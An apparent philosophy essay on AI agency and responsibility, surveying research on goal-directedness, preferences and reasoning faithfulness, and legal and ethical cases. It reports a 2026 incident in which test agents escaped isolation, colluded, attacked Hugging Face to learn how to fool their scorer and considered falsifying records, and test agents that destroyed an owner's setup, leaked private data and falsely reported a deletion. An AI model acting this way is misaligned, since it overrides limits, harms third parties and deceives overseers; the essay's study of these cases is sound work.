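### Profiles instead of a single verdict

Dung, whose objection to Butlin concerned acting for reasons, thinks that a yes-or-no verdict on agency leaves out too much. He describes a system by its position on five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: the system aims for certain states in many situations and restores them after a disturbance. At a higher level, it works out the value of possible outcomes before choosing.
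- Autonomy: it can start behaving without an invitation. At a higher level, it relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in.
- Efficacy: it affects the world without someone else acting for it. A system that only gives people information has none, and one that changes a virtual world has a little.
- Planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, using a learned sensitivity to what its actions make possible later.
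- Intentionality: it acts for reasons.

A system needs some goal-directedness to score on any other dimension of agency. A robot that moved entirely at random might run unaided and affect its surroundings, but it wouldn't be an agent. Beyond that, a system can score high on some dimensions and low on others. Dung gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes and scores high on everything except efficacy. One system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one, so many pairs of systems can't be ranked.

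Chai and Railton also prefer profiles, but they use seven capacities: representing the environment and one's options, having goals, forming expectations about how good each option is, choosing between options, planning while keeping track of progress, learning from results, and autonomy. They don't credit a motion-sensitive light switch with much agency, although it responds to its surroundings. They see little reason to deny that a robot vacuum that maps the room and checks for dust is an agent with a low profile. Barandiaran's conditions excluded the vacuum because it doesn't sustain itself. Chai and Railton don't require agents to sustain themselves, since they want to explain how a system uses information to get something done.

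They define autonomy as the capacity to exercise the other six more or less without outside control. This fits the order of explanation better than the popular argument does, because a system with none of the six has nothing to exercise, no matter how long people leave it alone.

Early chatbots have a low profile on both accounts. Dung says that ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy because it only starts acting when someone sends it a prompt, and that language models lack efficacy because they only produce text. He was writing in about 2023, before current agents existed, and he limited the point about efficacy to models that nobody had "augmented in some way". Tools are such an augmentation, so his account leads to a different conclusion about systems that have them. Chai and Railton describe an agent with tools that buys a cinema ticket. Its user names an evening, and the agent checks what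 is showing, reads reviews, considers the user's tastes and pays, without instructions for any of these steps.

The table assesses four systems on Dung's dimensions and on learning, which comes from Chai and Railton. Dung discusses only chess programs and chatbots, and he does not assess them on every dimension in the table.

| | Thermostat | Chess program that taught itself | Chatbot answering one prompt | Long-running agent of 2026 |
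|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Doubtful, since a simple rule describes it as well | Plays to win | Slight, perhaps predicting text accurately | Pursues a task past many obstacles |
| Autonomy | Reacts unprompted, but only as built | Moves when its turn comes, using what it learned | Waits for a prompt | Can run for days after one request |
| Efficacy | Heats a real room | Low, on a virtual board | None until someone uses the text | High on computers, low elsewhere |
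| Planning | None | Many moves ahead | Within one answer | Over hours or days, with notes |
| Learning | None | From past games | In training, then only from the prompt | In training, then from results and notes |
| Intentionality | None | None on Dung's conditions | Disputed | Disputed |

The thermostat scores higher than the chatbot on efficacy, which is a good reason not to add up the scores. The 2026 agent's autonomy depends partly on what we count as part of the agent. A timer triggers OpenClaw's check every half hour. If the timer is part of the agent, the agent starts itself; otherwise, something else prompts it. The choice makes little difference, because the agent does the same things either way.

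The entries for goal-directedness and intentionality matter more, and they need evidence about what the systems actually do.

### Whether they use their abilities for the goal

An agent may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it isn't really trying. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two. They put language models in a simulated world of blocks and gave them goals that required gathering information, careful thought and carrying out a plan. They also tested each model on the component steps alone, to estimate how well it would do if it used all its abilities. In simplified form, the measure is

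goal-directedness = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*ₘ − *R*₀)

where *R* is the model's result, *R*₀ is what random behaviour would achieve, and *R*ₘ is what the model's own abilities would allow. Suppose the goal is a tall tower, random stacking reaches 40 centimetres, and a model could reach 100 but stops at 85. Its score is 45/60, or 0.75. A much weaker model that could reach only 60 centimetres, and did, would score 1.

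Most of the models scored below 1, and instructions to try harder made only a moderate difference. A model's score was fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something about the model and not just the task. But the researchers supplied all the goals, so the results show only how far a model pursues a goal it has been given, not whether it has any others.

A goal also has to last. In a 2025 study of "goal drift", Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal in a simulated share-trading job, then pressured them to pursue a different one. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, but every model they tested drifted to some degree.

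Results from 2026 are mixed. Shapira and colleagues expected their agents to use the half-hourly checks to keep working towards goals by themselves. For example, an agent that needed an email account could have added the remaining steps to its own checklist. The agents rarely did this and instead asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told one of them to act autonomously. Faults in the scheduling software may partly explain this, but the pattern continued after the repairs. Five months later, OpenAI had the opposite problem with agents that wouldn't stop.

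Some researchers hope to measure agency more directly. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, take three criteria from Davidson: an agent's actions rest on beliefs and desires, follow rationally from them, and can be explained by them. They propose to track agency by "empowerment", which measures how much a system's choice of action affects what it expects to observe:

empowerment = maximum of *I*(*A*; *O*) over ways of choosing *A*

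Here *A* is the action, *O* is the observation, and *I* is the information that one carries about the other. If two buttons reliably turn on two different lights, the empowerment is 1 bit. If both buttons turn on the same light, it is 0. The worked example is a simulated creature in a T-shaped maze with cheese on one side, a shock on the other and a cue it can check first. Changing the creature's model of the maze produces versions with no, some and high empowerment.

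Wilson and colleagues haven't measured empowerment in a language model, and empowerment alone would be a strange measure of agency. A prisoner in a bare cell has very little empowerment but is still an agent, while a machine that presses working buttons at random could have plenty without wanting anything. Wilson and colleagues do build preferences into their simulated creature, but it is much harder to find out whether a language model has any.

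### Whether they have stable preferences

On the standard view, somebody who acts for a reason wants something. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for wants in language models by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, over and over. They then checked how well a single scale of value explained the answers. If each outcome *x* has an average value *μ*(*x*) and a spread *σ*(*x*), the model should prefer *x* to *y* with probability

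*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*(*x*)² + *σ*(*y*)²) )

where Φ is the standard bell-curve function that turns a difference into a probability. Equal averages give an even chance, and a large gap makes the answer nearly certain.

A scale like this can't describe someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Such cycles became rarer as models got larger, and in the largest they made up less than 1 per cent of cases. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions instead of offering pairs, the largest models picked their most valued outcome more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that language models develop real value systems, some of them unpleasant. GPT-4o, for instance, seemed to value people's lives differently depending on their country.

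Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticised this in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They found that models' answers to questions about values varied a lot with small changes in format. The comparison of lives had also forced GPT-4o to pick one side. When they gave it a neutral option, it mostly chose that option.

The criticism weakens the particular rankings more than the finding of consistency. But consistent answers can reflect habit rather than desire. A person who has no preference between two identical coins, but always picks the left one when pressed, will answer very consistently without caring about left-hand coins. A desire should also affect what a system does when nobody is asking about its desires, and an experiment that consists of questions can give only indirect evidence of that.

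### Whether their stated reasons move them

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this reasoning produced the answer, that would be some evidence that they act for reasons. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had presumably made the difference, so an accurate account of its reasoning would include the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning included it in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

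In another experiment, the researchers trained models in six settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99 per cent of the questions, but in five of the settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

People also leave out influences on their choices when they explain them. In a 1970s study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings and never mentioned position. The hints do show that a language model's written reasoning is not a direct record of what produces its answer. But they don't show that language models never act for reasons, just as the stocking study doesn't show that shoppers never do.

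Written reasoning may be more informative on harder tasks. A model can pick B on a quiz without writing anything down, but it can't keep a long calculation going unless it writes down the intermediate steps. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that the written reasoning is more informative in such cases because the model has to rely on it. The 2026 study of grid worlds is a reason not to take this too far, since it found no consistent link between changes in belief and changes in favoured action. But OpenAI's experience that summer supports the argument, because the agents' reasoning was a good guide to what they were about to do. OpenAI says that its system for monitoring written reasoning was not running on the evaluations that went wrong, and that it would otherwise have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

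### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent had to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and almost all the trouble came from agents stuck on these.

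METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and got onto the internet. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained control of some of its servers. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. According to OpenAI, agents broke further into its research systems over the following days, until an alert on 19 July led to their discovery.

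Early reports made the agents sound almost innocent. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) ran the heading "The AI didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task" above an account of agents looking for answers that would help them pass the test. A month later, METR concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to find answers. Many of them already had a way to work out their flags, but they had read about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had got the flag by the intended method. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made that check, so the attack did nothing for their scores.

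The agents also recognised that their actions were unethical and outside their task. According to METR, they joined the attack because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that were using the message board before the attack joined in.

There is reason for some caution about these motives. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices to review about 1,300 very long records, so they left much of the reading to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also chose the period they would cover, although it and METR agreed on the questions. The investigators inferred the motives largely from written reasoning, which may leave things out. But the reasoning fits the behaviour here, since agents that only wanted the flags would have had little reason to continue for days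 once they could work them out.

### What the agents were after

The most deflationary reading is that the agents were pursuing the goal OpenAI gave them by means OpenAI didn't want. AI researchers call this reward hacking, and OpenAI treats it as a main cause. The company says that attempts to find hidden files and probe the testing system became more common during a training run that helped produce the main model involved, and that the training then reinforced them.

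This reading is right about where the behaviour came from, but it uses the word "assigned" too loosely. OpenAI wanted to know whether the agents could exploit the software, and a forged pass would not have shown whether they could. A pupil who breaks into the school office to find out how the examiners mark essays wants a good mark, whereas her teacher wanted her to learn to write essays. The agents seem to have wanted a pass in the same way, or at least to have behaved as one would expect if they did. They resemble the game program that learned to move right instead of collecting the coin.

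Helping the group may have begun as a means to the same end, since a trick that one agent discovered could help all of them. Helping would then be an adopted subgoal, which nobody assigned but which serves a further goal. Yet some agents risked ruining their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. METR describes "recruiters" that looked for agents with little of their working budget left and pressed them to volunteer. An agent with no chance of passing neither lost nor gained anything by agreeing. OpenAI also found agents that had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and worked to get access and information for the collective. Their helping no longer looks like a means to passing their own tasks. OpenAI suspects that the habit of communicating carried over from training in which it had taught agents to work in teams.

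Finding out how to fool the scorer was probably the agents' own goal, if that means a goal that guided their behaviour and that no person shared. Nobody at OpenAI wanted them to do it. The border collie that rounds up the neighbour's ducks has a goal of its own in the same sense.

There is little evidence for anything stronger. Passing a test and helping one's peers have nothing to do with self-preservation, so the incident does not support the idea that these systems have the kind of goals living things have. At least a fifth of the agents whose records METR examined showed an interest in falsifying the record of their actions, but in every case METR saw, the agents' reasoning was about deceiving the automatic scorer, not people.

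The episode is better evidence on whether agents can question their own aims, as Korsgaard requires for rational action. One agent noted in its reasoning that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Then another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first one went ahead. Other agents looked at the board, called the attack unethical and refused to take part. An agent that objects to its own plan and then acts on the objection does at least the outward part of what Korsgaard describes. The agent that paused raised an objection but then went against it. People also do this. In Stanley Milgram's first experiment on obedience, 26 of 40 volunteers gave what they believed were the strongest electric shocks because a man in a laboratory coat told them to continue, and many of them had protested before doing so.

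Developers train models to turn down harmful requests, but training also lies behind the attack. If being an effect of training is a reason to doubt the refusals, it is also a reason to doubt the attack. Stronger evidence against settled values is that agents in very similar circumstances acted differently, and most acted wrongly.

The group itself might have been an agent, though not a very unified one. Its members sometimes called it a "swarm" or a "collective". They divided up the work, and when one agent asked the others to hold off, many did. Chai and Railton think companies can pursue goals that don't reduce to those of their members. But a company has procedures that settle what it will do. On the message board, some agents ignored requests to pause, blocked one another's work and argued about tactics.

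These systems ran for days without anybody intervening, but that does little to support the popular argument that they are agents, because a sump pump can do the same. The better evidence is that they kept looking for a way to pass as one approach after another failed. That evidence would have been nearly as good if OpenAI had been watching from the first day and blocked every attempt.

### Agents that obeyed almost anyone

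For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks early in 2026 talking to six AI agents and trying to make them fail. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases in which the researchers succeeded. They say that words such as "believed" and "refused" refer only to what the agents observably did and reported, and they do not claim that the agents are moral agents or have any inner experience.

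In one case, a researcher called Natalie emailed a made-up password to Ash, an agent belonging to another researcher, Chris, and asked it to keep the secret. She later asked Ash to delete the email, but it had no tool for deleting messages. After she pressed it for some time, it offered to reset its whole email account, checked with her twice and did so. Chris lost a set-up that had taken a long time to install. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, although Ash had reported that it was gone.

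Most of the other failures also came from agents giving in to whoever was talking to them. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails because he said he was in a hurry. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number in one of its owner's emails, then handed it over when the same person asked for the whole email. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was "done responding" to a conversation, but replied again each time somebody spoke to it.

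These agents planned and used tools, and Ash found an inventive workaround when it had no way to delete something directly. They have some claim to be agents on accounts that require only the pursuit of goals. But they were not consistent about whose goals they pursued. If the last person to speak was insistent enough, they gave that person's wishes far more weight than their owner's. The OpenClaw agents gave up their aims far too easily, unlike the ExploitGym agents, which pursued an aim too rigidly. It would be hard to credit an agent that gave up its aims so easily with values of its own, even if it ran unattended for a year.

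The agents also had a poor grasp of what they were doing. Shapira and colleagues say that they lacked a "self-model", the ability to tell when a task was beyond them and they ought to hand it back. Agents turned short requests into background programs with no way of stopping, reported success and moved on. Ash made both the shopper's mistake and the detective's in Anscombe's example, because it hadn't deleted the secret but said that it had. The researchers think better engineering will fix some of these faults. They are less hopeful about others, because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stretch of text and has no reliable way to tell them apart.

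The agents sometimes did better. After Doug had refused to move the file and Mira had agreed to, their owner reminded both of them to check their email. They posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel and read each other's. Doug then warned Mira, unprompted, that the researcher was using the same approach on both of them and that the request looked like a trick. Mira agreed and said it would stop doing such things for the researcher. It also asked their owner how cautious it should be.

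## Moral agency, moral status and who answers for harm

An AI agent that warns another about a suspicious request, as Doug warned Mira, behaves a little like a conscientious employee. But even if it is an agent, it may not be capable of deserving praise or blame, or of being wronged. A company whose product is an agent might also try to shift blame onto the product.

### Why nobody blames a bear

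Formosa and colleagues give the example of a bear that steals food from campers. The bear is conscious, wants the food and adjusts its behaviour to get it, so it is an agent on most accounts. But nobody thinks it deserves blame for theft, because it isn't a moral agent.

Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, describes two capacities that philosophers generally take to be necessary and jointly sufficient for moral agency. One is the capacity to choose one's acts freely, which at least means that the agent's behaviour comes directly from itself. If somebody injects a man with a drug that makes him helplessly angry, the man hasn't freely chosen what he does next.

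A moral agent also knows right from wrong, and Himma breaks this knowledge down into several abilities. The agent needs concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and it must grasp basic principles, such as that it is wrong to hurt people deliberately without a very good reason. It must also notice which facts make a principle relevant and apply the principle correctly in clear cases. Someone who could recite the rule against murder but couldn't see that it forbids setting fire to a person would lack this knowledge.

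The bear lacks moral concepts, while current AI agents at least appear to have them. A language model can explain what "permissible" means and apply a moral rule to a new case, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident called the attack unethical. Whether this amounts to knowledge depends partly on whether the models have beliefs. Whether they choose freely depends on what freedom requires, and List's conditions are easier to meet than most.

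Himma thinks both capacities require consciousness. He also argues that it is rational to praise or blame only beings that can feel something like pride or shame, so blaming a machine that felt nothing would be pointless.

This may well be right about scolding, but a being could do wrong even if scolding it achieved nothing. In "Moral Agency Without Consciousness", Jen Semler defends the possibility of unconscious moral agents. According to the MINT Lab, a philosophy of AI research group, she argues that an unconscious being could act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality.

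Suppose an unconscious machine refuses to put a powder in someone's tea because it is poison, but would have added it if it were sugar. The machine is responding to the fact that matters morally. Himma could reply that the machine doesn't understand why death or pain is bad. People born unable to feel physical pain can still understand that it is wrong to hurt others, but they know other kinds of suffering, so their case doesn't show that a being with no experiences at all could understand this.

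### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders do not include beliefs or desires in their three criteria for agency, nor do they require them for moral agency. In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), they count an agent as a moral agent if it can perform actions that cause moral good or evil. An observer chooses a level of abstraction and sets a threshold for the agent's behaviour. For instance, a hospital program that learns to set drug doses would be morally good as long as every dose stayed within the safe range, and morally evil if it gave a patient too much.

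Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for an outcome if it is the source of that outcome. It is responsible only if it also deserves praise or blame, which may require intentions. A rescue dog that finds a skier under the snow may think it is playing a game, so it deserves no moral praise, but it is still the source of the rescue. Floridi and Sanders also suggest counterparts of punishment for harmful programs, such as monitoring and modifying them, disconnecting them from the network, or deleting them without a backup.

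The distinction is useful after an accident, because the hospital's engineers have to find and change the system that gave the overdose, and they can do that without knowing whether it has a mind. But "accountable" usually means more than being the source of something. When we hold a person to account, we ask her to explain and justify what she did, and we expect her to take our objections seriously. Disconnecting the dosing program involves none of this, so it is closer to repairing equipment than to holding someone to account.

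Formosa and colleagues compare three toasters, based on James Moor's classification of machines, to show what Floridi and Sanders leave out. An ordinary toaster may burn somebody's hand. A safer one has a warning light because its designers wanted to prevent burns. An imaginary third toaster switches on its light because it has worked out that it has a duty to warn people. Only the third is a candidate for moral agency, and they think it handles too narrow a range of situations to qualify. They allow that a machine that weighed moral principles well in a wide range of new situations might have a limited kind of moral agency, even without consciousness.

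### Matthias on learning machines

If a machine that does harm isn't to blame, then presumably some person is. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody is. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the instructions tell the operator what it will do, so control passes to her from the manufacturer. She answers for the results if the machine works as described, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't.
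3. A machine that keeps learning after its sale changes the rules it acts by. The manufacturer can no longer predict what it will do in a given situation.
4. Often the operator can't supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information that she lacks.
5. So there are harms over which neither of them had enough control to be responsible.

A candle illustrates the second step. Someone who burns her house down while using a candle in the normal way is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

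Matthias's example of a learning machine is a lift system in an office tower. It adapts to traffic by trial and error, so errors are part of how it works and not a fault in its construction. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting. His absence costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can say that the system had changed its own settings since installation and that nobody could have predicted the delay. Matthias thinks we can't do without such machines, so he concludes that moral practice and the law will have to change.

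The last step of the argument moves too quickly from the manufacturer's inability to predict a particular act to its lack of responsibility for the harm. Someone who keeps a leopard in her flat can't predict whom it will bite or when, but she is responsible for the bite because she knew it might happen. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee against errors. But a driver with worn brakes also has only statistical knowledge, and we blame him if he crashes. In a footnote, Matthias himself accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning.

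Some cases remain in which everyone took reasonable care and the machine still did harm. This can also happen with machines that don't learn. Matthias describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, and nobody is to blame. We would call this an accident, and it doesn't seem to leave a gap in responsibility that needs to be filled.

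### Sparrow on killer robots

A gap in responsibility is more troubling when the harm looks like a crime. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be expensive, but they don't justify the killing, and a human who did the same would be put on trial.

Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility and rejects all of them. The programmers built the system to make its own choices, so it will make some they neither foresaw nor wanted. The commanding officer ordered its use, but the more it chooses its own targets, the less responsible he is for those choices. The machine can't be responsible because it can't suffer, so nobody could punish it.

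In *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, Danaher (2017) quotes what he calls the classic statement of the responsibility gap argument, from Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons. Sparrow says we could insist on holding the officer responsible for what the weapon does, but officers would then sometimes answer "for actions over which they had no control". He also thinks a war is just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

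The argument depends on what "autonomous" means. If the weapon only flies and fires without help, the officer is as clearly responsible as one who lays a minefield. If it governs itself by its own values, it seems to be to blame, whether or not anyone can punish it. Sparrow needs something in between, and he compares his weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but aren't fully responsible for them. The comparison is good, but it doesn't excuse the officer, because we severely blame people who send children to war.

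Other critics accept that someone must answer for the deaths and look for a suitable person. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. The victims' families would then have somebody to hold to account, though accepting responsibility wouldn't make that person guilty, just as resigning over an official's mistake doesn't make a minister guilty of it. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to decide who is responsible.

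### Machines as junior partners

In his reply, "Attributing Agency to Automated Systems" (2018), Sven Nyholm grants that these machines have a limited form of agency. He says a self-driving car has it because the car pursues a goal, represents the road and keeps to traffic rules. But he denies that the car acts independently. People start it, choose the destination, watch how it performs and change its software, so he thinks we should see it as collaborating with them, under their supervision.

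Nyholm compares this to a parent and child who rob a bank together. The robbery is the parent's idea, and the parent supervises while the child does most of the work. The child is certainly an agent, but the parent is to blame. Nyholm thinks responsible agency includes the ability to understand criticism of one's actions and to respond by defending or changing one's conduct. He thinks cars and weapons lack this ability.

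To find out who is responsible, we should ask who supervises the machine, who can stop it and who can update it. For a self-driving car, that may be the manufacturer rather than the person sitting in it. A manufacturer that collects data from all its cars and updates their software overnight may be better placed than any driver to notice and correct dangerous behavior.

This is a good answer to the idea that a machine's agency must reduce ours. It works less well when nobody is supervising, as when OpenAI's agents ran for days in July 2026 before anyone at the company noticed what they were doing. But people who start a collaboration can be responsible for failing to supervise it, just as a parent who drops the child off at the bank and leaves is still part of the robbery.

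### The Volkswagen fraud

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests. The software switched on equipment that reduced emissions during a test and switched it off on the road, where emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit. Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, note that although the fraud depended on the software, nobody seems to have blamed it.

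They explain this with three notions of agency. The software had causal agency, because it affected what happened. The managers and engineers had intentional agency, because they acted on intentions. Johnson and Verdicchio add "triadic agency", which belongs to a user, a designer and an artefact together. At Volkswagen, the managers were the users, who wanted a car that performed well and met the emissions standards. The engineers were the designers, and the software was the artefact. The fraud needed all three, but only the people were responsible for it, because only they had intentions.

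Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that the company has replaced its engineers with an AI and told it to pass the test without making the car more expensive. The AI comes up with the same trick, and the managers learn only that the car has passed. Johnson and Verdicchio look for responsibility among the people who ordered and built the AI. The managers may have ordered a system that would solve problems whether or not the solutions were legal. The engineers who built it may have neglected to ask what it was for. Johnson and Verdicchio expect the chain of events to lead back to human decisions, however long it is.

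This case was futuristic in 2018 but is no longer far-fetched, since METR has reported that models rewrite tests to raise their own scores.

Johnson and Verdicchio argue that an AI can't have intentions because AI is computational and intentions are not, but they admit that they have no decisive evidence against the view that a mental state could be computational. Their conclusion about responsibility has better support. They see responsibility as a way of getting people to behave well, so they conclude that it should fall on those who can prevent harm.

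That reason doesn't exclude machines in principle. If blaming an AI agent made it and others like it more careful, Johnson and Verdicchio would have a reason to blame it. Criticism can change what a language model does for the rest of a conversation, but a developer who retrains it can change much more. So for now, their reasoning favours holding the developer responsible, whether or not the model has intentions.

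### Sripada on fixed rewards

The philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada accepts that a complex reinforcement learner can deliberate, plan and choose. In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada argues that such a learner still can't be truly responsible for what it does.

A reward function is the rule that decides what earns an agent a reward. If an agent's reward function favours cheese over grapes, the agent might still get grapes by accident, or because it was wrong about which path led to the cheese. But if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it will choose cheese every time. It can't learn to prefer grapes, because the reward function determines what counts as an improvement when it learns.

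Suppose the reward function favours something bad. The agent can't knowingly and competently do good instead, and it can't learn a better aim. Sripada concludes that, intuitively, it isn't morally responsible for the bad things it does. Unlike some traditional arguments against responsibility, this one doesn't assume that prior causes determine everything we do.

Sripada considers several ways the agent might still be responsible. Adding random choices only makes the agent harder to predict. If it can choose among reward functions, it needs a higher-order reward function to choose by, and somebody must set that one in advance. Designers could tell the agent to do whatever morality requires, but others could tell theirs to do whatever serves its selfish interests. The selfish agent might work out a sound moral principle and still have no motive to follow it.

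It isn't clear how well this describes an AI agent built on a language model. Developers use rewards to adjust the model's weights, but the finished agent need not contain a reward function. It may also pursue something other than what earned the reward, like the game program that went right instead of collecting the coin. That seems to be a mistake in the training, since nothing in the finished program need be aiming at the coin, though Sripada could call it the program's mistake.

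The final intuition is also open to doubt. A man who values cruelty so deeply that he could be kind only by accident doesn't seem to have an excuse, and many people would call him wicked. A woman who couldn't bring herself to betray a friend seems to deserve credit for her loyalty. Sripada might say that we give these verdicts because we assume that both could have come to value other things. Perhaps we do, but he also says it is an open empirical question whether human beings are reinforcement learners, and if we are, then by his argument we have the same excuse as the machines.

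### Agency as something people confer

Most of these arguments treat agency as something a machine has or lacks. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, draw on sociology and anthropology to reject this assumption. They hold that agency is a status people attribute to one another, that this status is closely connected to holding one another accountable, and that its attribution can vary with the observer and the setting.

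Some languages give grammatical clues to these attributions. In Samoan, for example, a speaker can mark "the boy" differently in a sentence like "the boy threw the rock", where he is the doer, than in "the boy fell". Timaite and Castelle also mention a study in which some people who had talked to a chatbot saw it as an agent and others didn't. Timaite and Castelle would rather ask how people come to treat an AI as an agent that can answer for its actions, which some sociologists call the "social licensing" of agency.

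They add that firms stand to gain from this licence. If people come to believe that a product acts by itself, they may blame the product for its failures instead of the company that sold it.

Firms may well have this incentive, but it doesn't show that their products aren't agents. Suppose a bank loses a fortune and says that one trader acted alone. The bank has an incentive to say so, which is a reason to check the claim more closely, but the claim may still be true. Investigators would have to read the trader's messages to find out.

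The claim that agency is only an attribution would undermine the usual debate more, but it creates a problem for critics of the firms. If being an agent just means being treated as one, a company that persuaded everybody to treat its chatbot as an agent would have made it one. Nobody could then accuse the company of misleading the public about what the chatbot was.

People can also be wrong about who is an agent. Before the Civil War, the law of the American South treated enslaved people as property for most purposes, but courts tried them for crimes. Their owners recognised their agency when it suited them. This was wrong partly because enslaved people were always agents, regardless of how the law treated them.

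The social account is much more convincing about accountability. A company owes damages because people have set up courts and rules that require it to pay, and a different society could arrange this differently. Timaite and Castelle could say that accountability is the part of agency that matters for policy. Their argument would then be a reason not to let a firm's choice of words settle who answers for a harm, but it would leave open whether the machine has the capacity to act.

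### How described autonomy changes people's judgements

Psychologists can test whether describing an AI as autonomous shifts blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American volunteers short stories in which an AI hacks bank accounts for money. In one version, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking banks. In another, the user only asks it to make money and the AI decides how. In the third, the AI also comes up with the goal, because it wants more influence over society.

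Each person read one version and rated the AI and the user from 0 to 100. The paper says that 159 people took part, though its groups of 54, 56 and 52 add up to 162. The average ratings were:

| What the AI decided | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The means | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The goal and the means | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

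The gaps between the AI and the user were all statistically significant and ranged from 0.44 to 0.96 standard deviations. Once the AI had chosen the crime, whether it had also chosen the goal made no significant difference to causal ratings, even though a machine that sets its own goals is far more autonomous than one that only chooses the means.

Carro and Lagnado see an effect of autonomy in these results, but the user asks for a crime only in the first version. The user's blame could therefore fall in the other versions because the user has done nothing wrong. It would probably also fall if the user had asked a human assistant to make money and the assistant had robbed a bank.

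Another of their experiments swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a human to make money and the human decided to hack the banks. People gave the human a blame rating of about 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same decision, so they didn't judge the AI as they would a person.

A further experiment, with 160 participants, added the company that had developed the AI. In one story, the company skipped its safety tests. In the other, it ran them, learned that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway. Participants rated the company as a major cause in both stories. Including the company lowered the ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI.

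These results ease the worry about firms a little, because participants could see the AI as an important cause and still blame its developer. But they knew from the stories exactly what the developer had done wrong. The experiments don't show whom people would blame if all they read in a news report was that "the agent decided" to empty an account.

### A tribunal and a parliament

A Canadian case tested whether a company could avoid responsibility for what its chatbot told a customer. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket immediately and claim the discount within 90 days. This was wrong, as another page of the website showed, and the airline refused to pay.

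Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal said this implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

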